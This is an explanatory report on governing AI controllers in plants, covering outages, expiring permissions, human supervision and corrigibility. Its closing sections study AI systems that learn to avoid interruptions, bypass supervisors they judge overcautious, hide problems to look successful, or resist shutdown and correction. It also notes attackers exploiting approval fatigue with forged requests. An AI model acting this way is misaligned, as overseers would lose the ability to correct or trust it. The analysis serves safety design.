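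The EU Machinery Regulation requires a deliberate human action to restart a machine after any stoppage, but allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. Without that exception, a chemical reactor's cooling pump that stopped during a brief power failure would have to wait for an operator, and the reaction could overheat in the meantime. Under the regulation, losing or regaining a network connection must also not cause a hazard, in particular an unexpected start. This rule would have covered the Goonyella truck, but the regulation does not apply to Australian mines.

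### Whether the rules should stay with the machine

Yates uses Goonyella to support his view that an AI system's rules and log should be kept at the machine, because control that depends on a network is lost when the network fails. He considers cloud control a step backwards from the PLC because it makes the plant depend on a network that used to be an enhancement.

His arithmetic shows how often the problem would arise. A contract for 99.9% availability, which he calls common among satellite providers, allows the connection to be down for 0.1% of the year:

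0.001 × 8,766 hours ≈ 8 hours 46 minutes

If the tank's AI controller kept running during that time while its rules were in the cloud, it would set the inflow 526 times a year without a check.

The real gap may also be larger than the contract figure, because many contracts exclude outages shorter than 60 seconds, according to Yates. Ten 50-second drops a day would add up to about 51 hours a year without breaching such a contract. Larger failures also happen. In July 2025 a software fault cut one satellite provider's global connectivity to 16% for two and a half hours. In February 2024 a single misconfigured network element at an American carrier caused a 12-hour outage that affected 125 million devices.

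These figures leave out the number of outages, which matters at least as much as their total length. A site could use up its 526 minutes in one long outage or in 526 one-minute outages. In the second case it would reconnect 526 times a year, and the Goonyella truck moved when it reconnected.

Yates's example also fits his argument imperfectly here. The truck was safe while the link was down because it stood still. A truck following a rule stored on board would have had the same collision if the rule had been to resume when the link returned. In Western Australia, the two trucks had not lost contact. Local enforcement would have helped only if the machine had followed a better rule and could detect, or learn from someone on site, that a person was nearby.

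His argument is stronger for the tank, because an AI controller can go on acting throughout an outage. The operating envelope and the log belong in the PLC or in a computer beside it, where they cost little and keep working. Yates says that no published standard from IEC or its American counterpart IEEE yet covers how to govern AI during a network outage, so a plant has to require this in its own specification.

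### Stopping, carrying on or letting permission expire

A machine that loses contact needs an instruction about what to do next, even if its rules are stored on site. The simplest instruction is to stop, although the machine must then be restarted later. Stopping suits a mine truck on a level road, where standing still harms nobody. It suits the tank less well, because closing the inlet disturbs the unit upstream and may leave the waterworks short.

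Another choice is to keep running within tighter operating limits. The Department of Mines and Petroleum notes that restricted modes may be appropriate after certain non-critical events. The engineer has to choose limits that are safe without any information from the network. For example, the maintenance office might open a permit for work in the bund while the link is down. The AI controller would not receive it, so the engineer has to assume that a crew is already there whenever the link is down and cap the level at 2 metres, the usual limit while a permit is open.

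A permission that expires unless renewed falls between the two. For instance, every minute the site's server could renew the AI controller's permission to set the inflow for the next ten minutes. If the renewals stop, the AI keeps setting the inflow for up to ten minutes, and then the PLC's fixed rule takes over.

| Length of outage | Stop at once | Reduced envelope | Ten-minute permission |
|---|---|---|---|
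| 30 seconds | Inlet closes and someone has to restart the process | AI continues at a lower level | No effect |
| 15 minutes | Inlet stays closed until a restart | AI continues at a lower level | AI runs for about ten minutes, then the PLC takes over |
| 9 hours | Waterworks may run short | AI continues, and nobody off site can correct it | PLC holds the level until someone reinstates the AI |

The length of the permission determines how often the AI has to give up control. Suppose the year's 526 minutes of outage consist of fifty outages of 5 minutes and one of 4 hours 36 minutes. A ten-minute permission would expire once and a one-minute permission 51 times, and each time someone would have to return control to the AI. But ten minutes is far too long for a truck, which travels more than 8 kilometres in that time at 50 km/h. A truck's permission might last one second, in which the truck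 would travel about 14 metres.

Designers of software agents have reached a similar arrangement for a different reason. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that ordinary access systems assume a person is present when a task begins, but an agent that places orders every night starts without one. Its design separates the long-term delegation from a short-lived authority to act, and supplies the latest rules before each cycle. The plant's ordering agent would start each night with the current list of suppliers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise calls for continuous validation and automatic revocation of permissions, and for permissions in critical infrastructure to adapt to the risk.

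The server has to check relevant conditions before it renews the permission. If it renews the permission whenever it is switched on, the permission shows only that the server has power. For the tank, the server could require that two level gauges agree, that the operating envelope has not changed and that an operator has responded to a prompt within the last hour. The operator's response is the weakest of these conditions, because a person can learn to answer prompts by reflex.

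### Old orders and missing records

When a link returns, the machine and the control room may have different records of what happened and different plans for what should happen next. Suppose that at 02:00, just as the link fails, the shift supervisor orders the tank filled to 3.9 metres. At 02:30 a repair crew uses a panel beside the gate to open a permit for work in the bund. The order arrives when the link returns at 03:00. It was a proper order from an authorised person, but carrying it out would now endanger the crew.

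*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a way to reject such orders. Each change in what the agent may do starts a new "authority epoch", and the software checks the epoch at the moment an action would take effect. If the supervisor's order is marked epoch 41 and the permit has since started epoch 42, the PLC rejects the order and the supervisor has to issue a new one. The same check could have held the trucks in Western Australia if sending out the recovery crew had started a new epoch and so cancelled the trucks' last command.

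Shajari tested the approach in software in only one domain, and it works only where the equipment allows a check just before the action. A pump that accepts a one-hour program and then runs by itself allows no such check after the first second. Epochs can also diverge during an outage. The crew on site might lower the limit to 2 metres while the process engineer at head office raises it to 3.5. Choosing the newer limit could then flood the crew's workplace, so the PLC should apply the lower one until the engineer has resolved the conflict.

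On the tank, reconnection could follow this order:

1. The PLC keeps the tank in its current safe state and accepts stop commands immediately.
2. The two sides exchange limits and cancelled permissions, and apply the stricter version of each.
3. The PLC measures the level and flows afresh, since the last values in the control room are an hour old.
4. Both sides discard orders from before the outage, except stops.
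5. The PLC uploads its log, and the control room marks the period of the outage.
6. The operator checks the result and gives the AI a new permission.

Stop commands are treated differently because carrying out a late one on this tank loses some production, whereas carrying out a late fill command could hurt someone. A plant with a cooling pump would need an exception, since a late command to stop the pump could be as dangerous as a late command to start a truck.

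Joining the logs can put events in the wrong order if the machines' clocks disagree. If the PLC's clock is three minutes slow, the combined record may show the AI opening the valve before the permit existed, when it actually opened it afterwards. Numbering the entries preserves their order within one machine's log but not between two. On reconnection, the plant should therefore record the difference between the clocks before correcting them.

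A complete log is also useful only if the company discloses it. Cruise left the dragging out of its mandatory crash report, although the car's records showed it. The company was criminally charged and paid a $500,000 fine. Yates treats the omission as a governance failure separate from the car's decision to move.

### Recalling a faulty model

The strongest objection to purely local authority is that it makes a faulty model hard to recall. Suppose a supplier discovers that its latest AI controller, used in forty plants, misjudges the level when the gauge is dirty. Two of the plants are offline. If each plant's equipment has sole authority over its own controller, the offline plants will run the faulty version until their links return, and any of the other 38 could ignore the recall. Yates himself raises the question of a recall during an outage, but leaves it to the engineer who reviews the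 design.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal structure for AI agents. It uses the term "unmanaged exposure" for the time between revoking an agent's authority and the agent stopping. Its remedy is to void every credential derived from the revoked authority, including those of any sub-agents, so that stopping them does not depend wholly on the agent's cooperation. This works for the connected plants, but an offline PLC that has already accepted the controller's credential cannot receive the revocation.

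A permission that expires solves that problem without a message. If the supplier has to approve a renewal every ten minutes, the connected plants will stop using the model by ten past twelve, and the offline plants will have stopped within ten minutes of losing their links. But a mistake, a cyberattack or bankruptcy at the supplier can then shut the AI out of all forty plants at once. Anthropic's brief suspension of two models in June 2026 showed that a supplier may also have to cut off access for reasons unrelated to any plant.

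The plant can limit this power by letting only the AI's permission expire, while the PLC keeps its authority to run the tank. This is easy for a tank, but the Japanese distillation column would need people who could take over by hand within ten minutes, because conventional controllers could not do the job. Where a full recall would cause serious loss, *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends narrowing the agent's scope instead, on terms both sides agreed in advance. For example, the supplier might cap the tank's level at 3 metres until it has corrected the model.

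The supplier and the plant should each be able to withdraw the AI's permission, but the supplier should not be able to restore it alone. The process engineer has to test the corrected model first, as with any other update.

A site that is regularly offline for days cannot use a permission that expires after ten minutes. If its engineer chooses one that lasts a week, a recalled model may keep running there for up to a week, so she should give the AI narrower operating limits from the start.

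## How well people supervise automated plants

Even a plant with well-chosen limits relies on its operator to handle whatever those limits don't cover. She has to notice when a gauge has gone wrong or an approval looks odd, and then respond effectively. Recent experiments suggest that people are worse at this than they think.

### Faults that look like success

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI coding agent through six short programming tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. In the first round, they fixed the defect in 10 of 36 tasks. They then saw how their solutions had actually performed, and in the second round they fixed it in 18 of 35.

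In 79% of the cases where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had openly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when there was one faultless task in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the real drop may be much smaller.

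Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were tiny, but the pattern is plausible for a plant too. An operator who has worked beside AI controllers for years may still miss their mistakes if she knows little about tanks. Unlike a programmer reading code, she has to find the mistake while the tank keeps filling, though she also has alarms and a second gauge.

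### An AI adviser in a simulated chemical plant

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) came closer to industrial work by testing 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. One group had an ordinary alarm system and paper procedures. A second had alarms that the researchers had filtered and ranked by importance. A third had these filtered alarms and its procedures on screen. The fourth had the same setup as the third, plus an AI adviser that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and gave a short list of steps to take.

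Two of the three simulated faults affected the pressure in the methanol tank and set off few alarms. Participants with the AI adviser reacted and recovered faster than those who had only ranked alarms and on-screen procedures. The third fault hit the cooling system and set off a flood of alarms. The operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a colleague on site could repair the cooling. The adviser made no detectable difference to the outcome of this third fault.

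During the flood of alarms, participants with ranked alarms made fewer errors and kept the reactor going for longer than those without. The evidence on errors is fairly weak, because Amazu and colleagues compared the two groups on about 30 measures, and chance alone would produce one or two differences of that size. The evidence on how long the reactor kept going is stronger. The experiment had only about 21 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from the AI.

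The adviser helped least in the emergency, when an operator would most want its help. The participants had to switch failed automatic controls to manual, but the tank faults began only a minute into the test, so the experiment did not test how people take over after hours of watching.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why taking over is so hard. Designers tend to see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave her the tasks they don't know how to automate. In practice, these are monitoring the automation and stepping in when it fails. By then something is usually wrong with the process, so she needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But automation has taken away the easy daily work that would have built that skill.

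An experienced operator changes the level in a tank with a few adjustments, but one who is out of practice at manual control overshoots, waits for the gauge, and overcorrects. She then can't tell whether the level is swinging because of a fault or because of her own adjustments.

The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing, and she has ten minutes to get one after the tank's alarm sounds. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel.

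Watching the automation is no easier, and Bainbridge called it an impossible task. The plant bought the AI controller because it chooses the inflow better than a person does. The operator can't work out the right inflow every minute herself, so she can only judge whether the controller's choices look acceptable.

A good controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the tank develops a small leak. The AI raises the inflow slightly and the level stays at 3 metres, so the main display looks normal. The leak grows over several days until it exceeds what the inlet can supply. The level then drops quickly, and the operator has to deal with a large leak without knowing how it developed. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to report unusual movements in what they control, and to fail obviously. On the tank, the PLC could raise an alarm whenever the inflow exceeds the metered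 outflow for an hour while the level stays the same.

### How attention and skill wear away

*Vigilance loss* is the decline in a person's ability to notice rare events while watching something on which little happens. Bainbridge concluded from experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively under these conditions for more than about half an hour, much less than a 12-hour night shift. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy a number without noticing what it is. Automatic alarms can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail.

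*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates instead of looking for independent evidence. An operator may do nothing because no alarm has sounded, or follow wrong advice. Checking takes effort and nearly always confirms that the machine was right, so people learn to skip it. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking an AI's work at first, then handing the task over once it was doing a good job.

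Requests for approval encourage the same habit. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts. After enough harmless requests, people approve the next one without reading it. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit this by wearing reviewers down or by giving them a harmless-looking summary of a dangerous action. If the plant's ordering agent asks the supervisor to confirm 40 routine deliveries a night, the supervisor could approve a forged request along with them.

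*Mode confusion* occurs when a person believes a machine is in one mode while it is in another, and so misreads what it is doing or gives it the wrong command. It is most likely when the mode changes without anyone asking and the machine looks the same in both modes. In Western Australia, for example, stationary trucks drove off while operators were about to board them. If the AI's permission on the tank expired at 02:00 and the PLC's fixed rule took over, an operator who missed the change would still expect the level to fall when a repair crew opened a permit.

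*Skill fade* is the loss of an ability through lack of use. Bainbridge thought that the timing and size of operators' adjustments suffer most, and that people also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. If the AI hands back control of the tank twice a year and five operators share the shifts, each operator gets real practice about once every two and a half years. Later operators also lack the years of manual work that the first operators of an automated plant can draw on.

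### The cost of more automation when it fails

Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean how much of a task the machine does. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* illustrates this with alarms. An alarm that only signals that something is wrong has a low degree of automation, one that also identifies the problem has a higher degree, and one that also recommends a response has a higher degree still. The tank's AI controller is more automated than any of these because it both chooses the inflow and sets it.

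More automation improves performance in normal operation but tends to worsen it when the automation fails. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. People who take over after a failure can be slower or less accurate than people who never had automated help.

The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues (2014). They measured how closely performance followed the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 (always worse with more automation) to 1 (always better). Routine performance tended to improve with more automation, scoring 0.51 across 16 experiments. In nine experiments where researchers made the automation break down so that people had to take over, performance tended to be worse with more automation, scoring −0.34.

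The trade-off was steeper when the machine recommended or chose actions as well as analysing information. In the six experiments where it did this, the figures were 0.68 and −0.90, though the second is uncertain because few of the six included a breakdown. A likely explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep track of the situation as they do so.

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and the meta-analysis used only the order of the results, not their size. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in a complex workplace, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind rather than in degree. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence for the direction of the effect but a poor guide to how much worse a real operator would do.

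The plant could apply the finding to the tank by having the AI forecast demand and letting the operator choose the inflow. This would keep her in practice but give up most of the benefit of a controller that acts every minute. Because the PLC can hold the level if the AI fails, the plant can reasonably let the AI choose the inflow.

### How many machines one person can supervise

The answer depends first on how often each machine needs attention and for how long. If a truck runs by itself for *R* minutes on average and then needs *A* minutes of a person's time, the most trucks that person can serve is

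*N* = (*R* + *A*) / *A*

If each truck runs for 57 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one supervisor can handle at most 20 trucks. But a supervisor with 20 would be busy the whole shift, and trucks that needed help would often have to wait. With ten, the supervisor would be busy half the time.

How long machines can wait for attention may limit the number one operator can supervise more than her total workload does. Suppose one operator watches ten tanks. Each raises an alarm once a day on average, each alarm takes her seven minutes to deal with, and a tank trips if she hasn't dealt with its alarm within ten minutes. If a second alarm comes less than four minutes after the first, she finishes with it too late. If alarms are independent, about 2.5% are followed this closely by another, so a tank trips roughly once every four days, even though she spends only 70 minutes a day on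 alarms.

The number also depends on how much of the machine's work needs checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's, a difference that a supplier's accuracy figure would not reveal. At those rates, a reviewer who can check 300 actions per shift could cover about 765 actions by the first system and about 1,010 by the second.

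For now, companies seem to limit how long their agents run without human intervention. The same paper cites a survey of 86 agent systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The survey covered agents in many fields, and the figure doesn't apply to trucks or tanks.

Averages are least useful for setting staffing levels when many machines need attention for the same reason. A failed network or a power cut can set off alarms on all ten tanks within a minute, and no staffing ratio based on an ordinary day will cover that.

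### The Milford Haven refinery, 1994

On 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units at once at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit, and staff shut down most of the units it supplied. They kept one running, a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

A valve on that unit had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept feeding flammable liquid into a vessel that had no outlet. Once the vessel was full, the liquid flowed through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which carries surplus gas away to be burned safely. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, ignited 110 metres away and exploded, some five hours after the trouble began. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

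*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, found that too many alarms had made the operators' response less effective and that their screens gave them no overview of the process. But HSE also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had assessed for its consequences, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, so better alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion.

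A more attentive operator would still have seen a valve marked as open. She needed to compare the flow into the tank with the flow out, and the tank's display could make the same comparison. If the inflow and outflow readings are equal but the level is rising, at least one instrument is wrong, and a single alarm for that fault would be more useful than a dozen alarms about its consequences.

### What the evidence supports

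Baum and colleagues use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of a supervisor's tasks: planning the work, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. They think monitoring is the hardest to do well for long, which is one reason they favour anticipatory oversight. But a plant still needs some monitoring, and several remedies may improve it.

The evidence is strongest for **fewer and ranked alarms**. Both the simulated formaldehyde plant and Milford Haven suggest that they matter most when many things go wrong at once. The designer has to rank alarms by what the operator should do next, and keep hidden alarms available in case the ranking is wrong. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that an AI adviser can undo the benefit if its advice arrives as another stream of alerts.

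Bainbridge suggested **periodic manual operation** for a short period in each shift. Half an hour of it in a 12-hour shift would give up about 4% of the time in which the AI saves money. The mechanism is plausible, and the meta-analysis indirectly supports it, but neither shows how much practice is enough. Manual control has its own risks, so the tank's operator should practise when the level is low and no crew is in the bund.

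**Simulator drills** can cover faults that would be too dangerous to practise on real equipment. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach how a process behaves, but that training fast and accurate reactions requires a realistic one. Because no simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, she wanted training in general strategies, with faults known to the trainer but not to the trainee. She also pointed out that the most reliable plants, whose operators hardly ever have to step in, may need to spend the most on training.

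**Requiring a judgement first** means the operator records her own decision before seeing the machine's. This is meant to counter automation bias by making her think before she has an answer to agree with. It also takes time. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. The method therefore suits slow decisions, such as whether to fill the tank to 4.2 metres for a night, but would be a poor choice for an alarm that leaves ten minutes to respond.

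**Displays of intent** show what the machine is about to do. For the tank, this could be the planned inflow and expected level for the next hour, beside a clear sign of which controller is in charge. This directly addresses mode confusion, but there is little evidence that it improves performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues looked for an effect of display design and found none, though they had too few experiments to rule one out. Bainbridge wrote that operators won't watch a display of targets if the automation almost never fails, so the PLC should compare the expected level with the actual level and sound an alarm when they diverge.

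### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green (2022) argued that if people cannot oversee government algorithms as policies require, the requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors to people who had no real chance of correcting them.

The argument applies to the tank. Suppose the plant manager knows that the AI controller copes badly with a dirty gauge. Rather than pay for a better gauge, he writes in the safety file that an operator watches the controller at all times. The regulator is satisfied, and the controller goes into service. One night the gauge reads low, the operator fails to notice for seven minutes, and the tank trips. Investigators conclude that she wasn't paying attention. She has become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and the gauge is still dirty. If the file hadn't relied on an operator, somebody might have had to fix the gauge before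 the controller went into service.

The reply is that this describes bad oversight. A plant that installs a level switch specifies what it must detect and tests whether it does, and it could treat supervision the same way. The operator needs enough time to respond, information that doesn't all come from the AI, training for the faults she is supposed to catch, and the power to stop the process without asking permission. The plant would then measure whether she can do the job under those conditions. Baum and colleagues similarly distinguish an oversight role that someone carries out from one that an organisation has only assigned.

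*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several ways to put this into practice. An organisation can plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. It can rotate people between tasks to limit fatigue, and assign oversight only to people with the expertise to judge the work. It can also exclude anyone who benefits from approving the output. On the tank, that would rule out a supervisor whose bonus depends on production.

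Planted errors are the most useful of these proposals because they measure how quickly an operator notices a false reading. Every few weeks, a trainer could make the main gauge on the operator's screen read half a metre low while a colleague watches the true level. The trainer would record that time and what the operator did next. The drill would have to end at once if a real alarm sounded.

Bainbridge opposed artificially raising a computer's failure rate because the operator would stop trusting the computer. Telling the operator after each drill that the error was planted should reduce that problem. But in the coding experiment, the extra care that followed a visible failure may have worn off within a task or two. If so, occasional drills would be more useful for measuring an operator's attention than for maintaining it.

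An operator who catches all 20 planted faults might still miss 14% of such faults in the long run, because someone with that miss rate would catch 20 in a row about 5% of the time.

Green's criticism holds against any plant that names an overseer and does nothing more. It is much weaker against a plant that can show test results and acts on them. If the operators catch only half of the planted faults, the process engineer must use that figure to calculate how often the tank will trip or spill. She may then find that the AI controller cannot go into service until something else can catch the faults the operators miss.

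## Whether a system that plans and learns accepts correction

An operator can notice a fault and press the stop button in time, yet still lose influence over the system in the following months. The button closes the valve, but the AI that chose the inflow keeps learning or planning. If her interventions lower its score, it may change its behaviour so that she intervenes less often, without becoming any safer.

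Suppose the tank's AI controller keeps learning while it runs and is rewarded for keeping pumping costs low. Electricity is cheapest at night. The operator on Tuesday nights distrusts the gauge and switches to manual whenever the level passes 3.5 metres, while the operator on Wednesday nights rarely intervenes. The controller may learn to fill the tank on Wednesdays. The more careful operator would then have less say over how high the tank gets, even though the manual switch has worked every time.

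An agent that plans can also come to favor plans that avoid a stop, even if it has never been stopped. If the ordering agent needs the transfer pump until 03:00, a stop at 02:00 would make its plan fail, so it gives higher scores to plans in which nobody presses the stop button.

### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting a box indoors and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing for the trip. A trip outside earns 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather have it fetch boxes.

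An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions during learning do not change what it learns to do in the long run. To achieve this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's choice rather than an event in its environment. When the operator presses the button, the software substitutes a fixed behaviour, such as closing the inlet. Whether interruptions still distort learning depends on the learning rule.

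Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, store a value for each action in each situation. The value estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. After every step, the rule moves the stored value towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the *best* next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action *actually taken*

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the controller earns 1 point by starting to fill the tank at night. At the next step, the controller's best action is to keep filling, which is worth 10, but the operator may force it to close the inlet, which is worth 4. These invented figures give the following targets for night filling.

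| Rule | Not interrupted | Interrupted | Average if she interrupts half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sarsa | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 | 7.3 |

If filling by day is worth 8, the Sarsa controller moves its filling to the daytime and the Q-learning controller does not. Engineers call Sarsa *on-policy* because it learns the value of what the system does, including interruptions. Q-learning is *off-policy* because it can learn the best behaviour while the system is doing something else. Engineers can fix Sarsa with a small change, so that the update after an interruption uses an action the agent would have chosen itself.

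The proof for Q-learning assumes that the number of situations is finite, that the agent can get from any situation to any other, and that it never stops trying every action in each one. Chemical plants violate these assumptions, since nobody can return an exploded reactor to normal and no engineer would let a controller keep experimenting with the inflow at 4.4 metres. The proof also applies to agents that store values in a table, whereas many controllers estimate them with a neural network. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly, can easily be made safe in the same way.

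The proof also assumes that the agent sometimes ignores a press of the stop button, especially early in learning, because otherwise it might never find out what lies beyond the point where people stop it. Under one schedule in the paper, the chance of ignoring a press can be as high as 1 in √*n* after *n* visits to a situation, which is 1 in 10 after 100 visits and 1 in 100 after 10,000. But an emergency stop has to work on every press, so the plant should keep its hard-wired button and accept that the proof no longer covers the controller. The controller will then have no experience of what lies beyond the points where the operator always steps in, and its guesses about those situations can affect its choices elsewhere.

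*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examines the harder case of several controllers learning on one site. When an operator stops one tank's controller, the controller of a connected tank learns from flows that the stop has altered. Planned stops raise a different problem, because a safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. If maintenance staff stop it at 02:00 every night, it will not prepare for the stop, although it should.

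For the same reason, the agent learns nothing from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already chosen the right reward. If the Tuesday operator intervenes because residue makes the gauge read low, a safely interruptible controller will fill the tank too high again the next Tuesday. She can still stop it, but she has to do so every week until the process engineer lowers the limit or cleans the gauge.

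### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the worry that a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. As co-author Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper analyses a robot that treats a press of the switch as evidence about what people want.

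The robot in their game aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has three choices:

- **Act** at once and bypass the human.
- **Defer**, by proposing the action and letting the human allow it or switch the robot off.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.

Suppose the ordering agent is considering a transfer to the spare tank. It estimates a 0.7 chance that the transfer is worth +10 to the plant and a 0.3 chance that it is worth −20, because old residue in the tank would spoil the batch. The supervisor knows which is the case.

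Acting: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

Deferring to a perfect judge: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring gains 6 points, the expected loss that the supervisor prevents. If the supervisor's judgment is perfect, deferring is never worse than acting, however confident the agent is.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If she gets a fraction *e* of both kinds of case wrong, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.3 × (−20) × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

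This exceeds 1 only when *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%. Above that error rate, bypassing her is better for the plant by the agent's own estimate.

A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, the supervisor would stop 27% of good transfers but allow only 12% of bad ones. Deferring would then be worth 4.4.

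Of the supervisor's two kinds of mistake, only needless refusals give the agent a reason to bypass her. If she is tired and approves everything, deferring is worth 1, the same as acting, so the agent loses nothing by asking. If she catches every bad transfer but also blocks nine good ones in ten, deferring is worth only 0.7.

Waiting carries no penalty in the original game, but it does in a plant. If the penalty is 2 points, deferring is worth 5 − 13*e* and is the better choice only while she errs in fewer than about 31% of cases. If the penalty is 6 points or more, deferring is not the better choice even if she never errs.

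Certainty weakens the incentive further. The next table changes only the agent's estimate of the chance that the transfer is good.

| Agent's estimate | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring pays | The same, if waiting costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% | 42% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Deferring never pays |

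Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child an off switch. The danger is that the machine itself makes the estimate in the left-hand column. If the agent's data omit the residue in the spare tank, it may calculate a 99% chance that a transfer is right when the transfer will spoil the batch, and bypass a supervisor who is wrong in only 3% of cases.

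In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, too much uncertainty strengthened a robot's incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making a machine as unsure as possible.

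The game covers a single decision in which the robot can learn only from the human's response. If it had other sources of information, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide. The analysis also applies only to a machine built to serve a person's interests while unsure what they are. The tank's AI controller minimises pumping costs and takes that goal as given, so it learns nothing from a press of the button about whether the goal is right.

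In a plant, the game is most useful for finding where an agent has the most to gain from avoiding people, which is where the agent is confident and its supervisors are slow or overcautious. There, the engineer should make sure the agent cannot bypass its supervisors, for example by letting only a runtime governance layer command the pump.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask for more than a machine that puts up with being switched off. They call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the incentives that a goal normally creates to resist. It should not deceive them, and it should repair a broken safety measure or at least report it. They set out five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

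1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any further agents it creates also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Nayebi (2026) still uses this list of five requirements to define corrigibility. Soares and colleagues could not find a design that met all five, and they explain why several obvious designs fail.

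One is to make the machine uncertain about its goal, the approach the off-switch game later formalised. They object that designers also have to specify how the machine resolves its uncertainty, and may get that wrong. They imagine an AI that has to work out what satisfies people and discovers that drugs do. It would keep drugging people and resist being switched off, because it would be succeeding by its own measure. A supplier could make a similar mistake on the tank by letting the AI infer the operators' satisfaction from how rarely they intervene. The AI could then raise their measured satisfaction by hiding problems from them, and it would have a reason to resist an engineer who tried to change the measure.

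Another approach penalizes the machine for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues reply that the machine still gains by misleading people in ways the penalty doesn't cover, so it has an incentive to look for such ways. They think a well-designed machine would not look for them at all, and they compare the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counter the heating coil.

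Armstrong proposed *utility indifference*, which compensates an agent for being shut down with exactly what it expected to get otherwise. Suppose an agent expects 100 points from finishing its work. If it gets 20 points for being shut down, it gains by preventing people from pressing the shutdown button. If it gets 150, it gains by making them press it, perhaps by doing damage. Utility indifference gives it 100 points for being shut down, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown.

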